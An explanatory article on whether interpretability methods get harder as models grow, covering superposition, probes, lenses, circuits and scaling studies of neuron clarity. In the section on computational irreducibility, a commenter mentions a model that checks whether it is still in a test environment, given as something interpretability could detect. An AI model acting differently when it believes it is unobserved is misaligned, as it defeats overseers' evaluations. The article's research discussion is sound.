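# Whether interpretability methods will get harder as frontier models grow more complex

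## What does it mean to interpret a model, and what could get harder?

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a neural network in terms people can check. Engineers design a training process, which sets the network's weights, the billions of numbers that produce its behavior. Interpretability is needed because engineers don't choose these numbers and can't tell why a model gave a particular answer by reading through them.

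*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a review by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and more than a dozen other organisations, sets a practical standard for understanding a network. Knowledge of the network's mechanisms should let someone predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or achieve another practical goal, such as controlling that behaviour more precisely. The review describes two approaches. In reverse engineering, researchers break the network into parts, hypothesise what each part does, and test the hypothesis. In concept-based work, they start with a human concept, such as deception or grammatical number, and search the network for whatever represents it. With both approaches, researchers soon find that the parts they can see in a network are often not the parts that make sense to a person.

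### Inside a transformer layer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and outputs a probability for each possible next token. For each token in the text, the model keeps a running vector called the residual stream. At the start, this vector encodes little more than the token's identity and position. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back in. After the last layer, a fixed matrix called the unembedding converts the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), for example, examines a model with 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers per token.

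A layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between positions in the text. Each attention head computes a query from the current token's vector, and a key and a value from the vector at that position and at each earlier one. The better a key matches the query, the more of the corresponding value the head adds to the current token's stream. Because attention doesn't use later positions, only the last token's vector can draw on the whole input.

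The feed-forward block works on each position separately. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, applies a nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to the width of the stream. Each entry in the longer list is a neuron, which outputs one number per token. Roughly speaking, the better the incoming vector matches a neuron's input weights, the more of its fixed output vector the neuron adds to the stream.

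Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the whole layer in one line:

*r*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ₋₁ + *a*ᵢ + *m*ᵢ

Here *r*ᵢ is the residual stream after layer *i*, *a*ᵢ is what attention adds and *m*ᵢ is what the feed-forward block adds. Because every component only adds to the stream, researchers can ask what one component contributed and what happens when they remove that contribution.

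### Features, neurons and superposition

A feature is a property of the input, or of the model's own reasoning, that the network represents, such as the text being in French or the subject of the sentence being plural. Researchers usually think of a feature as a direction in the space of the network's activations, which are the values it computes while processing an input. On this view, an activation vector is the sum of the directions of all the features present, each multiplied by the feature's strength.

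The definition of a feature is loose. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three options. The first is any function of the input, which includes arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car". The second is any property that humans understand, which excludes a chemical structure that a protein-folding model has discovered but chemists have not. The third is any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. The paper uses the third, but acknowledges that it is slightly circular. This complicates any question about scale, because nobody can count a model's features without first choosing a definition.

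Models would be easier to interpret if each neuron represented one feature. Neurons are a sensible place to look for features because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron individually, which gives those axes a special status that the axes of the residual stream lack. One could rotate the residual stream, rotate the weights that read from it to match, and have an identical model with different coordinates. In image-recognition networks, neurons did partly correspond to single features. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, describes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) how early researchers found a neuron that detected cars, and traced how it drew on other neurons that detected wheels below the car's body.

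A neuron that responds to one concept is monosemantic. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated concepts. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) gives the example of a neuron in the vision network InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. An accurate description of such a neuron has to list the different concepts it responds to.

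The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap slightly. A space of *n* dimensions can have only *n* mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with *n*. The overlap causes interference, since reading one feature also picks up a little of the features that overlap with it. This interference is rare if most features are absent from most inputs.

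*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), includes an example small enough to check by hand. Three features share two dimensions, and their directions are arrows of length 1 at 120 degrees to each other: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Any two arrows have a dot product, or overlap, of −0.5. The stored vector is the sum of the active features' arrows, each multiplied by its feature's strength. The value read back for a feature is the dot product of the stored vector with that feature's arrow, with any negative result set to zero.

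| What is active | Reading of feature 1 | Reading of feature 2 | Reading of feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 at strength 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Features 1 and 2, both at strength 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Feature 1 at strength 1, feature 2 at 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| All three at strength 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With one feature active, the readout is perfect because the interference is negative and the zeroing step removes it. With two active at full strength, interference from the other feature halves each one's readout (1 − 0.5 = 0.5). A weak feature beside a strong one can vanish from the readout. In both cases the information is still in the vector, and a reader who knew that feature 3 was absent could solve for the other two exactly. With all three active at full strength, the information is lost because the arrows cancel and the stored vector is zero, so no method of reading can distinguish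 this case from one where no features are active.

How much this matters depends on how often features coincide. If the three are active independently, each on 1% of inputs, two or more coincide on about 0.03% of inputs. That rises to 50% if each is active on half of inputs. Some sets of features, by nature, rarely coincide. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) uses the example of rock, paper and scissors, three features that form a triangle in one plane. A player can make only one of these moves at a time.

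Elhage and colleagues showed that networks can learn such arrangements on their own during training. They trained small networks to compress five features of differing importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were always present, the network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, as a pentagon. They cautioned that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

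A polysemantic neuron does not prove superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that if a network stores two features at right angles to each other, but rotated 45 degrees from the neuron axes, both neurons respond to both features. The features still don't overlap and no information is lost, so someone who looked along the right directions would find them perfectly separate.

### How researchers read a network

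The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read one concept from a model's activations. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, uses the unfinished sentence "The keys on the table …" as an example. Researchers take the activation vector at the last token and look for a weighted sum of its entries that exceeds some threshold when the subject is plural. If one exists, the vector carries information about grammatical number. Levine repeats the standard warning that the probe may have found something merely correlated with the concept. To show that the model uses what the probe found, researchers have to intervene, for example by overwriting that part of the vector with its value from a different sentence and checking whether the verb changes.

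A probe can also do poorly on a feature that the model represents, so a poor result doesn't show that the feature is absent. Shi and colleagues analyze two features stored at opposite ends of a single dimension. No linear readout can explain more than half of the variation in either feature, however rarely they occur, but a readout that sets negative values to zero becomes almost perfect as the features grow rarer.

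A lens takes an internal vector and shows which words it promotes. The original version, the logit lens, comes from nostalgebraist's 2020 post *interpreting GPT*. A model normally uses its unembedding matrix to convert only the final vector into scores for words, but the logit lens also applies the matrix to vectors from the middle of the network. On the text "model with 175", from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper, the intermediate layers of the older model GPT-2 favoured "million" as the next word, and the final layers favoured a comma. The correct continuation was "billion". The readouts from the earliest layers were sometimes nonsense, perhaps partly because the method assumes every layer uses the same coordinates. A refinement, the tuned lens, learns a translation from each layer into the final one before applying the unembedding matrix.

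The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic introduced in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, uses cause and effect to estimate the translation from internal vectors to words. Researchers calculate how a small change to the vector at a given layer would shift the model's final vectors at that position and all later ones, then average the results over a thousand prompts to get one matrix per layer. Multiplying an internal vector by its layer's matrix and then applying the unembedding gives a ranked list of words that the vector tends to make the model produce, now or later. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, the lists included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the reply. In its basic form, the lens can only identify concepts that are single tokens, and its readouts over roughly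 the first third of the network are mostly noise.

Researchers use probes and lenses to find out what a vector contains. To label the network's units, which are far too numerous for people to go through by hand, they use a second AI model. This model looks at examples of text on which a unit is active and writes a plain-language description of the unit, which the researchers score by how well it predicts the unit's activity. A good score shows that the description matches when the unit is active, but not whether the network does anything with the unit.

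A circuit is a set of connected units that together carry out an identifiable computation. Amodei describes one that finds the capital of the state containing Dallas. A feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, which together with "capital" activates Austin. Arora and colleagues explain how to test a proposed circuit. After "The parents", a model should rate "are" as more likely than "is". Researchers hold every unit outside the circuit at its average value and measure how much of that difference remains, as a fraction of the whole model's. This fraction is the circuit's faithfulness, and a perfect circuit scores 1. They then hold the circuit's own units at their average values and leave the rest of the model unchanged. If the circuit is complete, none of the difference should remain.

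### Four meanings of "harder"

People who expect larger models to be harder to interpret can mean at least four different things, and evidence for one may be irrelevant to the others.

The most direct way interpretation could get harder is that a smaller share of a model's units can be described. If a short description could predict when a neuron is active for half the neurons in a small model but only a tenth in a large one, the large model's neurons would be harder to understand individually.

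But if the share holds steady and the model has ten times as many neurons, there are ten times as many descriptions to write and read, and the number of units becomes the obstacle. Amodei reports that Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, and he thought even a small model might contain a billion or more. An inventory of the whole model has to cover every unit, whereas explaining a single answer requires only the units that took part in it, and that number need not grow at the same rate.

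Interpreting a model could also *cost* more. The logit lens needs only weights that the model already has, but other tools require a training run of their own. One example is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Automated description also adds to the cost, because it makes up for a shortage of human readers by using more computing time. More money can solve this problem, since a tool can become very expensive without becoming any less accurate.

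Lastly, interpretation could get harder in terms of *coverage*, meaning that explanations account for less of what the model does. Every unit in a circuit might have a clear label while the circuit reproduces only a third of the behaviour it is meant to explain. Faithfulness measures how much of the behaviour a circuit reproduces on one narrow task. For claims about features more generally, Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels of evidence. At the lowest, some decoder can detect the feature; at the highest, an account of the feature correctly predicts what the network will do in cases the account was not fitted to. As models grow, a method could keep meeting the lowest level while failing to meet the highest.

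Some of these measures can improve while others get worse. For instance, a larger dictionary may improve coverage but increase the number of units and the resources needed.

Several trends in frontier models, the most capable models of their time, could affect any of the four. The models have grown larger. Many now split their feed-forward blocks into separate experts, and a small component called the router chooses a few of them for each token. Some newer architectures depart from the standard transformer in other ways, such as by replacing attention. Developers also increasingly train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well and can change the reasoning a model writes before its answer.

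## Why did many researchers expect larger models to be harder to interpret?

Researchers formed this expectation before anyone had much data on large models, and much of their reasoning was geometric. If networks store features in superposition, a wider network can hold vastly more of them, which leaves vastly more to find and describe. Other researchers expected the same because of what large models can do or how complex systems behave in general. Chris Olah, who led interpretability research at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic, expected larger models to be easier to interpret over part of the range.

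### Room for more features

A model's width, *d*, is the number of entries in its residual stream. The number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit in the stream grows exponentially with *d*. The growth rate depends on ε, the largest overlap allowed between any two directions, where overlap is the dot product of arrows of length 1 pointing in those directions. An ε of 0.1 allows angles between 84 and 96 degrees, according to *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (Luisto, 2025).

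Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, give a short version of the standard proof. Build each direction by flipping a coin for each of its *d* entries, writing +1/√*d* for heads and −1/√*d* for tails. Every such arrow has length exactly 1. The overlap between two of them is an average of *d* random signs, which is usually close to zero, and the chance that its size exceeds ε is at most 2 exp(−ε²*d*/2). A set of *m* directions has fewer than *m*²/2 pairs, so the chance that any pair overlaps too much is below *m*² exp(−ε²*d*/2). As long as this is less than 1, some sequence of coin flips must succeed. Solving for *m* gives

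*m* ≈ exp(ε²*d*/4)

Kainen and Kůrková discovered in 1993 that these exponentially large sets exist, according to *Blessing of dimensionality* (2018). *Approximation with Random Bases* (Gorban, Tyukin and colleagues, 2015) showed that vectors chosen at random will form such a set with probability close to 1.

Here is what the formula gives for the widths of some well-known models, most of them several years old:

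| Width | Model with this width | Directions at ε = 0.1 | Directions at ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | GPT-2 (small) | 7 | 2 |
| 4,096 | Llama 2 7B | 28,000 | 13 |
| 8,192 | Llama 2 70B | 780 million | 170 |
| 12,288 | GPT-3 | 2 × 10¹³ | 2,200 |
| 16,384 | Gopher | 6 × 10¹⁷ | 28,000 |

The figure in the top row is lower than the 768 exactly perpendicular directions that a 768-dimensional space has, because the formula gives only the number that random choice is guaranteed to achieve. Careful placement can fit more. Luisto warns that such estimates are poor below several thousand dimensions.

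At a fixed ε, quadrupling the width raises the count to its fourth power, which takes 28,000 to about 6 × 10¹⁷. People worry about this growth. But halving ε exactly cancels a quadrupling of the width, so the last column reaches 28,000 only at width 16,384. The count grows this fast only if larger models tolerate as much overlap as smaller ones do.

### Why a model may not use the room

Overlap that is harmless when one feature is active can add up when many are. Suppose *k* features are active at full strength. In the worst case, each one adds ε to the reading of some other feature, so the total error is *k*ε. To tell whether an on/off feature is present, the error has to stay below about 0.5, so ε can be at most 0.5/*k*. At width 16,384, this gives 6 × 10¹⁷ directions if five features are active at once, 28,000 if ten are, and only 13 if twenty are. With twenty active, this kind of superposition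 is useless, because the space already has 16,384 perpendicular directions.

In practice, errors of opposite sign partly cancel, and some arrangements of directions are better than random ones. But Garg and colleagues prove that no arrangement can do much better in the worst case if a weighted sum has to recover each feature. The width must grow almost as fast as the square of *k*, though only with the logarithm of the total number of features. A more elaborate decoder, which searches for the smallest combination of features that could have produced the vector, needs a width roughly proportional to *k*. A single neuron can't do this search, and Garg and colleagues show that its nonlinear function barely helps.

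They also point out that a layer can compute only as many weighted sums as it has neurons, so it can't extract exponentially many features one by one and must be doing something else.

Their work also shows that features can overlap heavily and still be perfectly readable, as long as the network reads each one along a different direction from the one it uses to store it. In their example, "happy" is stored as (1, 0) and "cat" as (0.5, 0.87), an overlap of 0.5. A probe along (0, 1.15) gives 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy", and a probe along (1, −0.58) does the reverse. So counting nearly perpendicular storage directions doesn't quite give the number of features a network can use.

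In *Representational Capacity*, Guha (2026) estimated ε, the overlap a model tolerates, for dozens of open models. The estimates came from the models' input embeddings, the fixed vectors with which tokens enter the residual stream. Guha measured the overlap between every pair of tokens in a model's vocabulary and set ε at the average plus two standard deviations, assuming that larger overlaps mostly reflect real relationships, such as the one between "cat" and "cats".

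The models fell into two groups. In one, mostly narrower models, ε was above 0.2 and the vectors were far from perpendicular. Luisto also found vectors far from perpendicular in several older models, with an average overlap of 0.27 in the smallest GPT-2 and 0.44 in one version of BERT. In Guha's other group, ε was below 0.1 and tended to be smaller in wider models, although Llama 2 70B was an exception. The vectors in these wider models were generally further apart, which left the extra room unfilled.

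Guha suggests that large models may need low interference to work reliably, or that there may be a limit to how many concepts are useful. Random initialization would be a simpler explanation for at least part of the trend. Random vectors typically overlap by about 1/√*d*, so their overlap shrinks as *d* grows even without training, and Guha finds that training changes the initial arrangement only modestly. If ε shrinks in proportion to 1/√*d*, then ε²*d* stays constant and the exponential growth disappears.

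But the evidence is thin. Few of the models had a width above 6,000, and Guha acknowledges that features need not follow the geometry of token embeddings. Guha's estimates of total capacity are even less certain. One formula gives room for about 40 million directions in Llama 2 7B, but a simpler version gives about 2 billion. The 40 million formula was fitted to experiments with at most 32,000 vectors, which a computer had spread as far apart as it could. Guha warns against relying on the absolute numbers and stresses that they describe how many directions could fit in the space, regardless of what the model has learned.

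Training data also limits how many features are useful to a network. A feature is useful only if it improves the network's predictions or reward, and widening the network adds nothing to the data. If the number of useful features grows more slowly than the room for them, a wider model could store them with less overlap and be easier to interpret. Elhage and colleagues found that superposition helps when features are rarely active, which depends on the data as much as on the width. The counting argument also assumes superposition, which Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire rejected in 2026.

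### More abilities, and concepts that people lack

A more capable model can do more things, so there is more to explain. A model that can prove theorems must contain mechanisms that a model limited to completing simple sentences lacks. Explaining the whole model therefore takes more work, though any single mechanism may be no harder to explain.

Unfamiliar concepts are a more serious obstacle. Evan Hubinger (2019), in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, a summary that Olah called "pretty accurate", reports that Olah expected models beyond human level to develop clear but increasingly alien concepts. When asked in the comments about AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that taught itself to play far better than any person, Olah speculated that it must have concepts human players lack. Ordinary image classifiers also had concepts that were new to Olah, who learned a lot from them about telling dog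 breeds apart. Olah hoped that people could learn such concepts with effort, but expected this to become harder as models became stronger.

Daniel Filan, reviewing Hubinger's post about a year later, used Go to show how much effort interpretability might take. Players had learned a lot from watching strong programs and checking the programs' estimates of who was winning. Filan knew of no new Go knowledge that had come from looking inside the networks, though it wasn't clear whether anyone had tried very hard.

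### Too complex to summarise

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott doubt that anyone can understand large models by working up from their smallest parts. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), an essay for AI Frontiers, they argue that these models are complex systems, with huge numbers of components, weak nonlinear connections between them, and behaviour that appears only at a certain scale. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by tracking every molecule, and few psychologists explain a decision neuron by neuron. Hendrycks and Hiscott want AI researchers to start from higher-level patterns too, and they favour representation engineering, in which researchers identify patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthen or suppress them.

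They also argue that an advanced model is too large to summarize fully. Its weights take up terabytes, while a person can take in about a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, engineers could presumably have built a much smaller model. A summary might cover the main patterns, but it would leave out the rare cases where no simple rule works, and those are often the dangerous ones.

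The argument from size is a strong argument against expecting a short explanation of a whole model, but Olah never expected one. Hubinger reports that Olah imagined something more like the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, which is too long for anyone to hold in their head but which engineers can consult and check piece by piece. Explaining one answer also takes much less work than explaining every possible answer. Descriptions can be short because they rely on what the reader already knows. For example, "text in French" is a sufficient description only for someone who knows what French is. Such short descriptions don't work if the model's concepts are alien, so the argument from size is strongest when combined with the argument from unfamiliar concepts.

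Hendrycks and Hiscott support their case with the field's record, including a 2023 DeepMind study of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. After months of intensive work, the researchers found a group of components that seemed to be involved in one task, but these explained less of the model's behaviour when the task's format changed slightly. The result is discouraging, but without the same study of a small model, it doesn't show that size was the problem.

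Peter S. Park made a related argument in 2022, in *The limited upside of interpretability*. Some systems are computationally irreducible, meaning there is no faster way to find out what they will do than to run them. Park believes ecosystems and brains are like this, and that very capable AI systems plausibly will be too. He compares detailed interpretability to the Human Brain Project, a $1.6 billion attempt to simulate the brain from the bottom up, which he considers a failure.

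A commenter named Erik replied that interpretability doesn't have to predict everything. Nobody can predict the chess program AlphaZero's exact moves without running it, but someone who knew roughly how it worked could predict that it would win. Similarly, researchers might find that a model checks whether it is still in a test environment, which would be important to know even if they couldn't predict its every action. Park agreed that detailed prediction was out of reach and remained somewhat pessimistic about the rest.

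Park's own analogy doesn't imply that interpretability keeps getting harder. He quotes a conjecture by the ecologist Brian Beckage and colleagues that predictability falls as ecosystems become more complex, then levels off past a threshold that may be quite low. If neural networks are similar, the small models that researchers study today may already be past the threshold, and a model a hundred times larger may be no harder to interpret.

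### The valley of confused abstractions

According to Hubinger, Olah thought that as models get stronger, they become harder to interpret, then easier, then harder again. Very simple models, such as linear regression, are easy to understand. Somewhat stronger models fall into what people came to call the "valley of confused abstractions", where they are too weak to represent the concepts they need and use muddled substitutes. As models gain capacity, their concepts become crisper and they become easier to interpret. Olah's example was InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, which was easier to interpret than AlexNet, from 2012. Olah expected this trend to continue until around human level, where alien concepts would start to make models harder to interpret. Hubinger thought this last stage might not happen if people had AI assistance with interpretation.

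The rising part of the curve depends on capable models converging on human-like concepts. This might happen because people and networks have to deal with the same world, so they could arrive at similar concepts independently. Dogs and wheels, for example, are real regularities, and a network that represents them accurately will classify photographs better than one that relies on loose mixtures of colour and texture.

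Filan was not persuaded by the evidence from image classifiers. The classifiers' concepts looked close to human ones, but researchers didn't know how the networks built them, and a wide enough search for images that strongly activate a neuron turned up bizarre pictures that resembled nothing. Filan also argued that a concept can be clear even if outsiders can't find it. People's concepts are clear to other people, yet neuroscientists can't recover them in detail from a brain's wiring and chemistry.

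The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda said he wasn't convinced that the valley exists for language models, in an exchange reproduced in the forum post *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?*. Tiny image models had turned out to be very hard to interpret, but one-layer transformers were easier to interpret than large ones. The post's author answered that this could still fit the curve, because one-layer transformers might be on the first peak and the large models of the time still in the valley. Nanda thought the curve had a different shape for language.

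The exchange shows a weakness in the curve. Its horizontal axis has no scale, so almost any comparison between two models can be made to fit by choosing where to place them. "Human level" doesn't help much as a reference point, since a model can be better than people at one task and worse at another. The post's author noted that GPT-3 was already superhuman in some respects.

Olah later commented under the same post, asking people not to take the graph too seriously. It came from a talk in about 2017 and had only been a vague intuition. Olah still saw some sort of pattern in image models. A network with no hidden layer that recognises handwritten digits is easy to understand, one with a single hidden layer is very hard, and larger ones become gradually clearer up to InceptionV1. But these observations were informal, and confused concepts were only one possible explanation. Overfitting, which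 means learning the quirks of individual examples, seems to make features less interpretable, and a harder set of training images leaves less scope for it, so the cause might lie more in the data than in the models. Alternatively, larger models might have less superposition, or the pattern might be specific to vision. Olah suspected a mixture, and thought superposition was the main factor in language models.

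A commenter on the post suggested that Nanda and Olah might both be right if they were measuring different things. Researchers may understand nearly all of a tiny transformer's few abilities. As models grow, researchers could understand more in total but a smaller share of what each model can do. Another reader pointed to *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, a 2023 study in which none of nine modern vision models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet. GoogLeNet is another name for InceptionV1, the model Olah used to illustrate the rise in interpretability he saw, so that rise may have stopped there.

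Researchers also disagree informally about which models are better to study. Some find that more of their techniques work on large language models, perhaps because these have more structured representations, while others still expect large models to be harder to interpret. They could both be right, because a tool can give a clearer signal on a large model even if the model as a whole is harder to understand. Either way, tools intended for large models need to be tested on them.

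### What researchers would have to measure

To assess the counting argument, it would help to know how many features models of different widths use and how many are active on a typical token. Both numbers are hard to get because researchers who extract features with a sparse autoencoder choose the size of its dictionary. A larger dictionary yields more entries even from the same model, so a raw count could reflect the dictionary's size more than the model's.

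If more capable models use more concepts that people lack, automated descriptions should predict their units' activations less accurately. Polysemanticity, where one unit responds to several unrelated things, would also reduce accuracy, so low scores alone wouldn't show that people lack the concepts. Stronger evidence would be units that respond consistently to something and affect the output, but that neither experts nor an AI can describe.

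Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument is mainly about coverage. Researchers could test it by looking for the circuits behind the same task in small and large models, then comparing how much of each model the circuit includes and how faithfully it reproduces the behaviour, especially in unusual cases. If the argument is right, circuits in large models should either include much of the network or fail in the unusual cases.

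Testing Olah's curve requires a longer series of models than any of these studies used. Comparing two models can show only that one is clearer than the other. Researchers would have to apply one measure to many models, preferably from the same family and trained on the same data, over a range wide enough to show clarity falling and then rising.

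## Do neurons become clearer or more mixed as models grow?

According to the most detailed measurements so far, a minority of neurons become clearer as models grow, and their number rises, but the rest of the network grows faster and seems to stay mixed. Researchers who averaged over all of a model's neurons had earlier found that clarity did not improve with size, or that it declined. Researchers still disagree about whether the rest of the network is as mixed as it looks.

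### Testing vision models on people

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), Roland Zimmermann, Thomas Klein and Wieland Brendel tested whether larger image models have clearer units. There were good reasons to expect this. Models trained on more images made mistakes more like people's, so perhaps they relied on more human-like features. A larger model could also have room to give more features a unit of their own.

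The study drew 84 units at random from each of nine models, from GoogLeNet with 6.8 million parameters to ConvNeXt-B with 89 million. A crowd worker saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that barely did. The worker then saw two new images and had to pick the one that activated the unit more. Thirty people judged each unit. Random guessing would have been correct 50% of the time.

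With real photographs as the examples, workers got about 80% right. Their accuracy barely changed with model size or with training on 400 million images instead of 1 million. They scored lower on the newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, than on GoogLeNet, although most differences between models were not statistically significant.

Even the 80% figure overstates how well people understood the units, because the two test images came from the extreme ends of each unit's response range. When Zimmermann and colleagues retested two of the models with images that were only slightly less extreme, accuracy dropped sharply. People had learned what made a unit respond most strongly, but they were much less able to predict how it responded to other images.

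The experiment covered only a thirteenfold range of sizes, and all nine models are tiny by current standards. Extending it would have been expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly seven thousand units would cost about $25,000.

### GPT-4 as the reader

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (*Language models can explain neurons in language models*, 2023) used GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, instead of people. GPT-4 described each neuron from the text excerpts that activated it most, then used only that description to predict the neuron's activity on each token of a text. The score was the correlation between predicted and real activity, so a perfect description would score 1 and a useless one about 0.

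OpenAI researchers described all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. The vast majority of descriptions scored poorly. Just over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, had descriptions that scored at least 0.8, and the researchers called most of these neurons "not very interesting" in OpenAI's summary of the work. When they varied the size of the model under study, scores fell steeply as it grew, according to *Automated Interpretability*, course notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024). OpenAI suggested that later layers might be the cause, since their neurons were harder to explain.

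This is the clearest early evidence that neurons get harder to describe as models grow, but the score depends on the describer as well as the neuron. GPT-4 wrote worse descriptions than people did. Scores were higher with more capable describers, and when GPT-4 revised descriptions after looking for counterexamples. A better describer might therefore remove some of the fall in scores.

The method also asked for one short description per neuron, which penalises any neuron that does several things. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) first split a neuron's activity into separate concepts and then refined a description of each. These descriptions predicted activity significantly better than descriptions written in a single pass. A list of concepts may describe a mixed neuron clearly, though lists take longer to write and use.

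Bills and colleagues also adjusted directions in one layer of GPT-2 XL to make them easier to describe. These directions averaged 0.72 on a more lenient version of the score, against 0.15 for the layer's neurons. They optimised the directions for this score, so some gain was inevitable, but a gap this large suggests that much of the layer's describable structure wasn't aligned with single neurons.

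*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) audited the GPT-4 descriptions and found that even the top-scoring ones reached a precision of only 0.64 and a recall of 0.50. Both would be 1 if a neuron were active on all the texts its description covers and on no others.

### Fewer neurons per concept

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), from the same month as OpenAI's result, pointed the other way. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues started from concepts instead of neurons. They trained probes for more than 100 features in seven Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and let each probe use only a few neurons. If a probe with one neuron does as well as a probe with 256, the feature is concentrated in that neuron.

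On average, features became concentrated in fewer neurons as the models grew. This was true of programming languages and facts about people, but parts of speech and compound words hardly changed. Gurnee and colleagues think other features split. A small model might have one neuron for text in capitals, while a large one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in computer code and people shouting online. A probe for capitals then needs more neurons in the large model, even though each neuron is more specific.

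The two results are compatible because they concern different neurons. Bills and colleagues scored neurons in general, whereas Gurnee and colleagues searched for the best neurons for a given concept. The best neurons could be getting clearer as models grow while the typical neuron gets harder to describe. To check this, researchers needed a way to find the clear neurons in many models without choosing the concepts in advance.

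### Matching neurons across models

In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons that recur across separately trained models. If two such models both have a neuron that responds to the same text, the neuron probably reflects something in the data rather than an accident of one training run. The researchers call these Rosetta Neurons, referred to here as shared neurons.

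To match neurons between two language models, the researchers ran the same text, about 10 million tokens, through both. Models divide text into tokens differently, so the researchers compared activity over stretches of text whose boundaries both models shared. They calculated the correlation between every neuron in one model and every neuron in the other, and counted two neurons as a match only if each was the other's closest counterpart.

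Requiring matches to be mutual removes many false ones. Every neuron has a closest counterpart in the other model, even if the two are not much alike. In that case, the counterpart is usually closer to a different neuron, so the pair is dropped. A match can still be fairly weak, because there is no minimum correlation.

The language models came from four families, Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5, and ranged from about 100 million to 30 billion parameters, or from 40,000 to 2 million neurons. Dravid and colleagues paired models of similar size from different families and counted the matches. In each series of pairs, the count followed a power law:

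shared neurons = *c* × (total neurons)^α

The number of shared neurons grew in proportion to the total number of neurons raised to a power α, which was between about 0.5 and 0.7. Because α was below 1, shared neurons increased more slowly than the network as a whole. The largest models had about fifty times as many neurons as the smallest. If α is 0.6, the number of shared neurons grows by a factor of 50^0.6, or about 10.5, and their share of the network falls to about a fifth of what it was.

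| Exponent | Growth in shared neurons when the network grows 50-fold | Their share of the network, relative to before |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.1-fold | 14% |
| 0.6 | 10.5-fold | 21% |
| 0.7 | 15.5-fold | 31% |
| 1 | 50-fold | 100% |

For instance, suppose 4,000 of a small model's 40,000 neurons (10%) were shared. With an exponent of 0.6, a model with 2 million neurons would have about 42,000 shared ones, or 2%. The larger model would have about ten times as many clear neurons to find, but a neuron picked at random would be only a fifth as likely to be clear.

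Dravid and colleagues found similar exponents in vision models. They matched models that recognise images with models that generate them, ranging from about 80 million to 5 billion parameters.

An earlier attempt to find such a trend was inconclusive. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), 4.2% of neurons in the smallest GPT-2 recurred across copies trained from different random starting points, compared with 1.2% in the next size up. But only 1.3% recurred in Pythia-160M, which is close in size to the smallest GPT-2, so the smallest GPT-2 may have been unusual.

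### Could the matching produce the trend by itself?

Larger networks offer more candidates for a match, so the count might rise even if the models had nothing in common. Dravid and colleagues ran the same procedure on networks with random, untrained weights and found few matches and no consistent trend with size. They also shuffled one trained model's activity, so that they were comparing the models' responses to different pieces of text, and found only about 20 to 100 matches, again with no power law. The shared neurons therefore depend on what the models have learned and on how they respond to the same input.

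Loosening the rule, so that a match could come from each neuron's several closest counterparts, produced more matches but similar exponents.

The direction of the trend is more certain than the exact exponents. Dravid and colleagues report that the power laws fit almost perfectly, but each was fitted to only three to six model sizes, and a straight line often fits three points well. Exponents of 0.5 and 0.7 also give very different predictions for much larger models. Unlike in the other model families, the number of shared neurons in DINOv3, a recent vision model, didn't rise steadily with size. Its developers had added a constraint that keeps its intermediate activations similar to those from earlier in training, and Dravid and colleagues suspect that this reorganised its neurons. If they are right, the trend depends on how a model is trained as well as on its size.

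### A limited budget for clean neurons

To explain the power law, Dravid and colleagues built a mathematical model in which a network has many features but can afford to keep only some of them separate. They rank the features by how much each helps the network's predictions, and assume that this importance falls as a power of rank:

*w*ᵣ ∝ *r*^(−β), with β greater than 1

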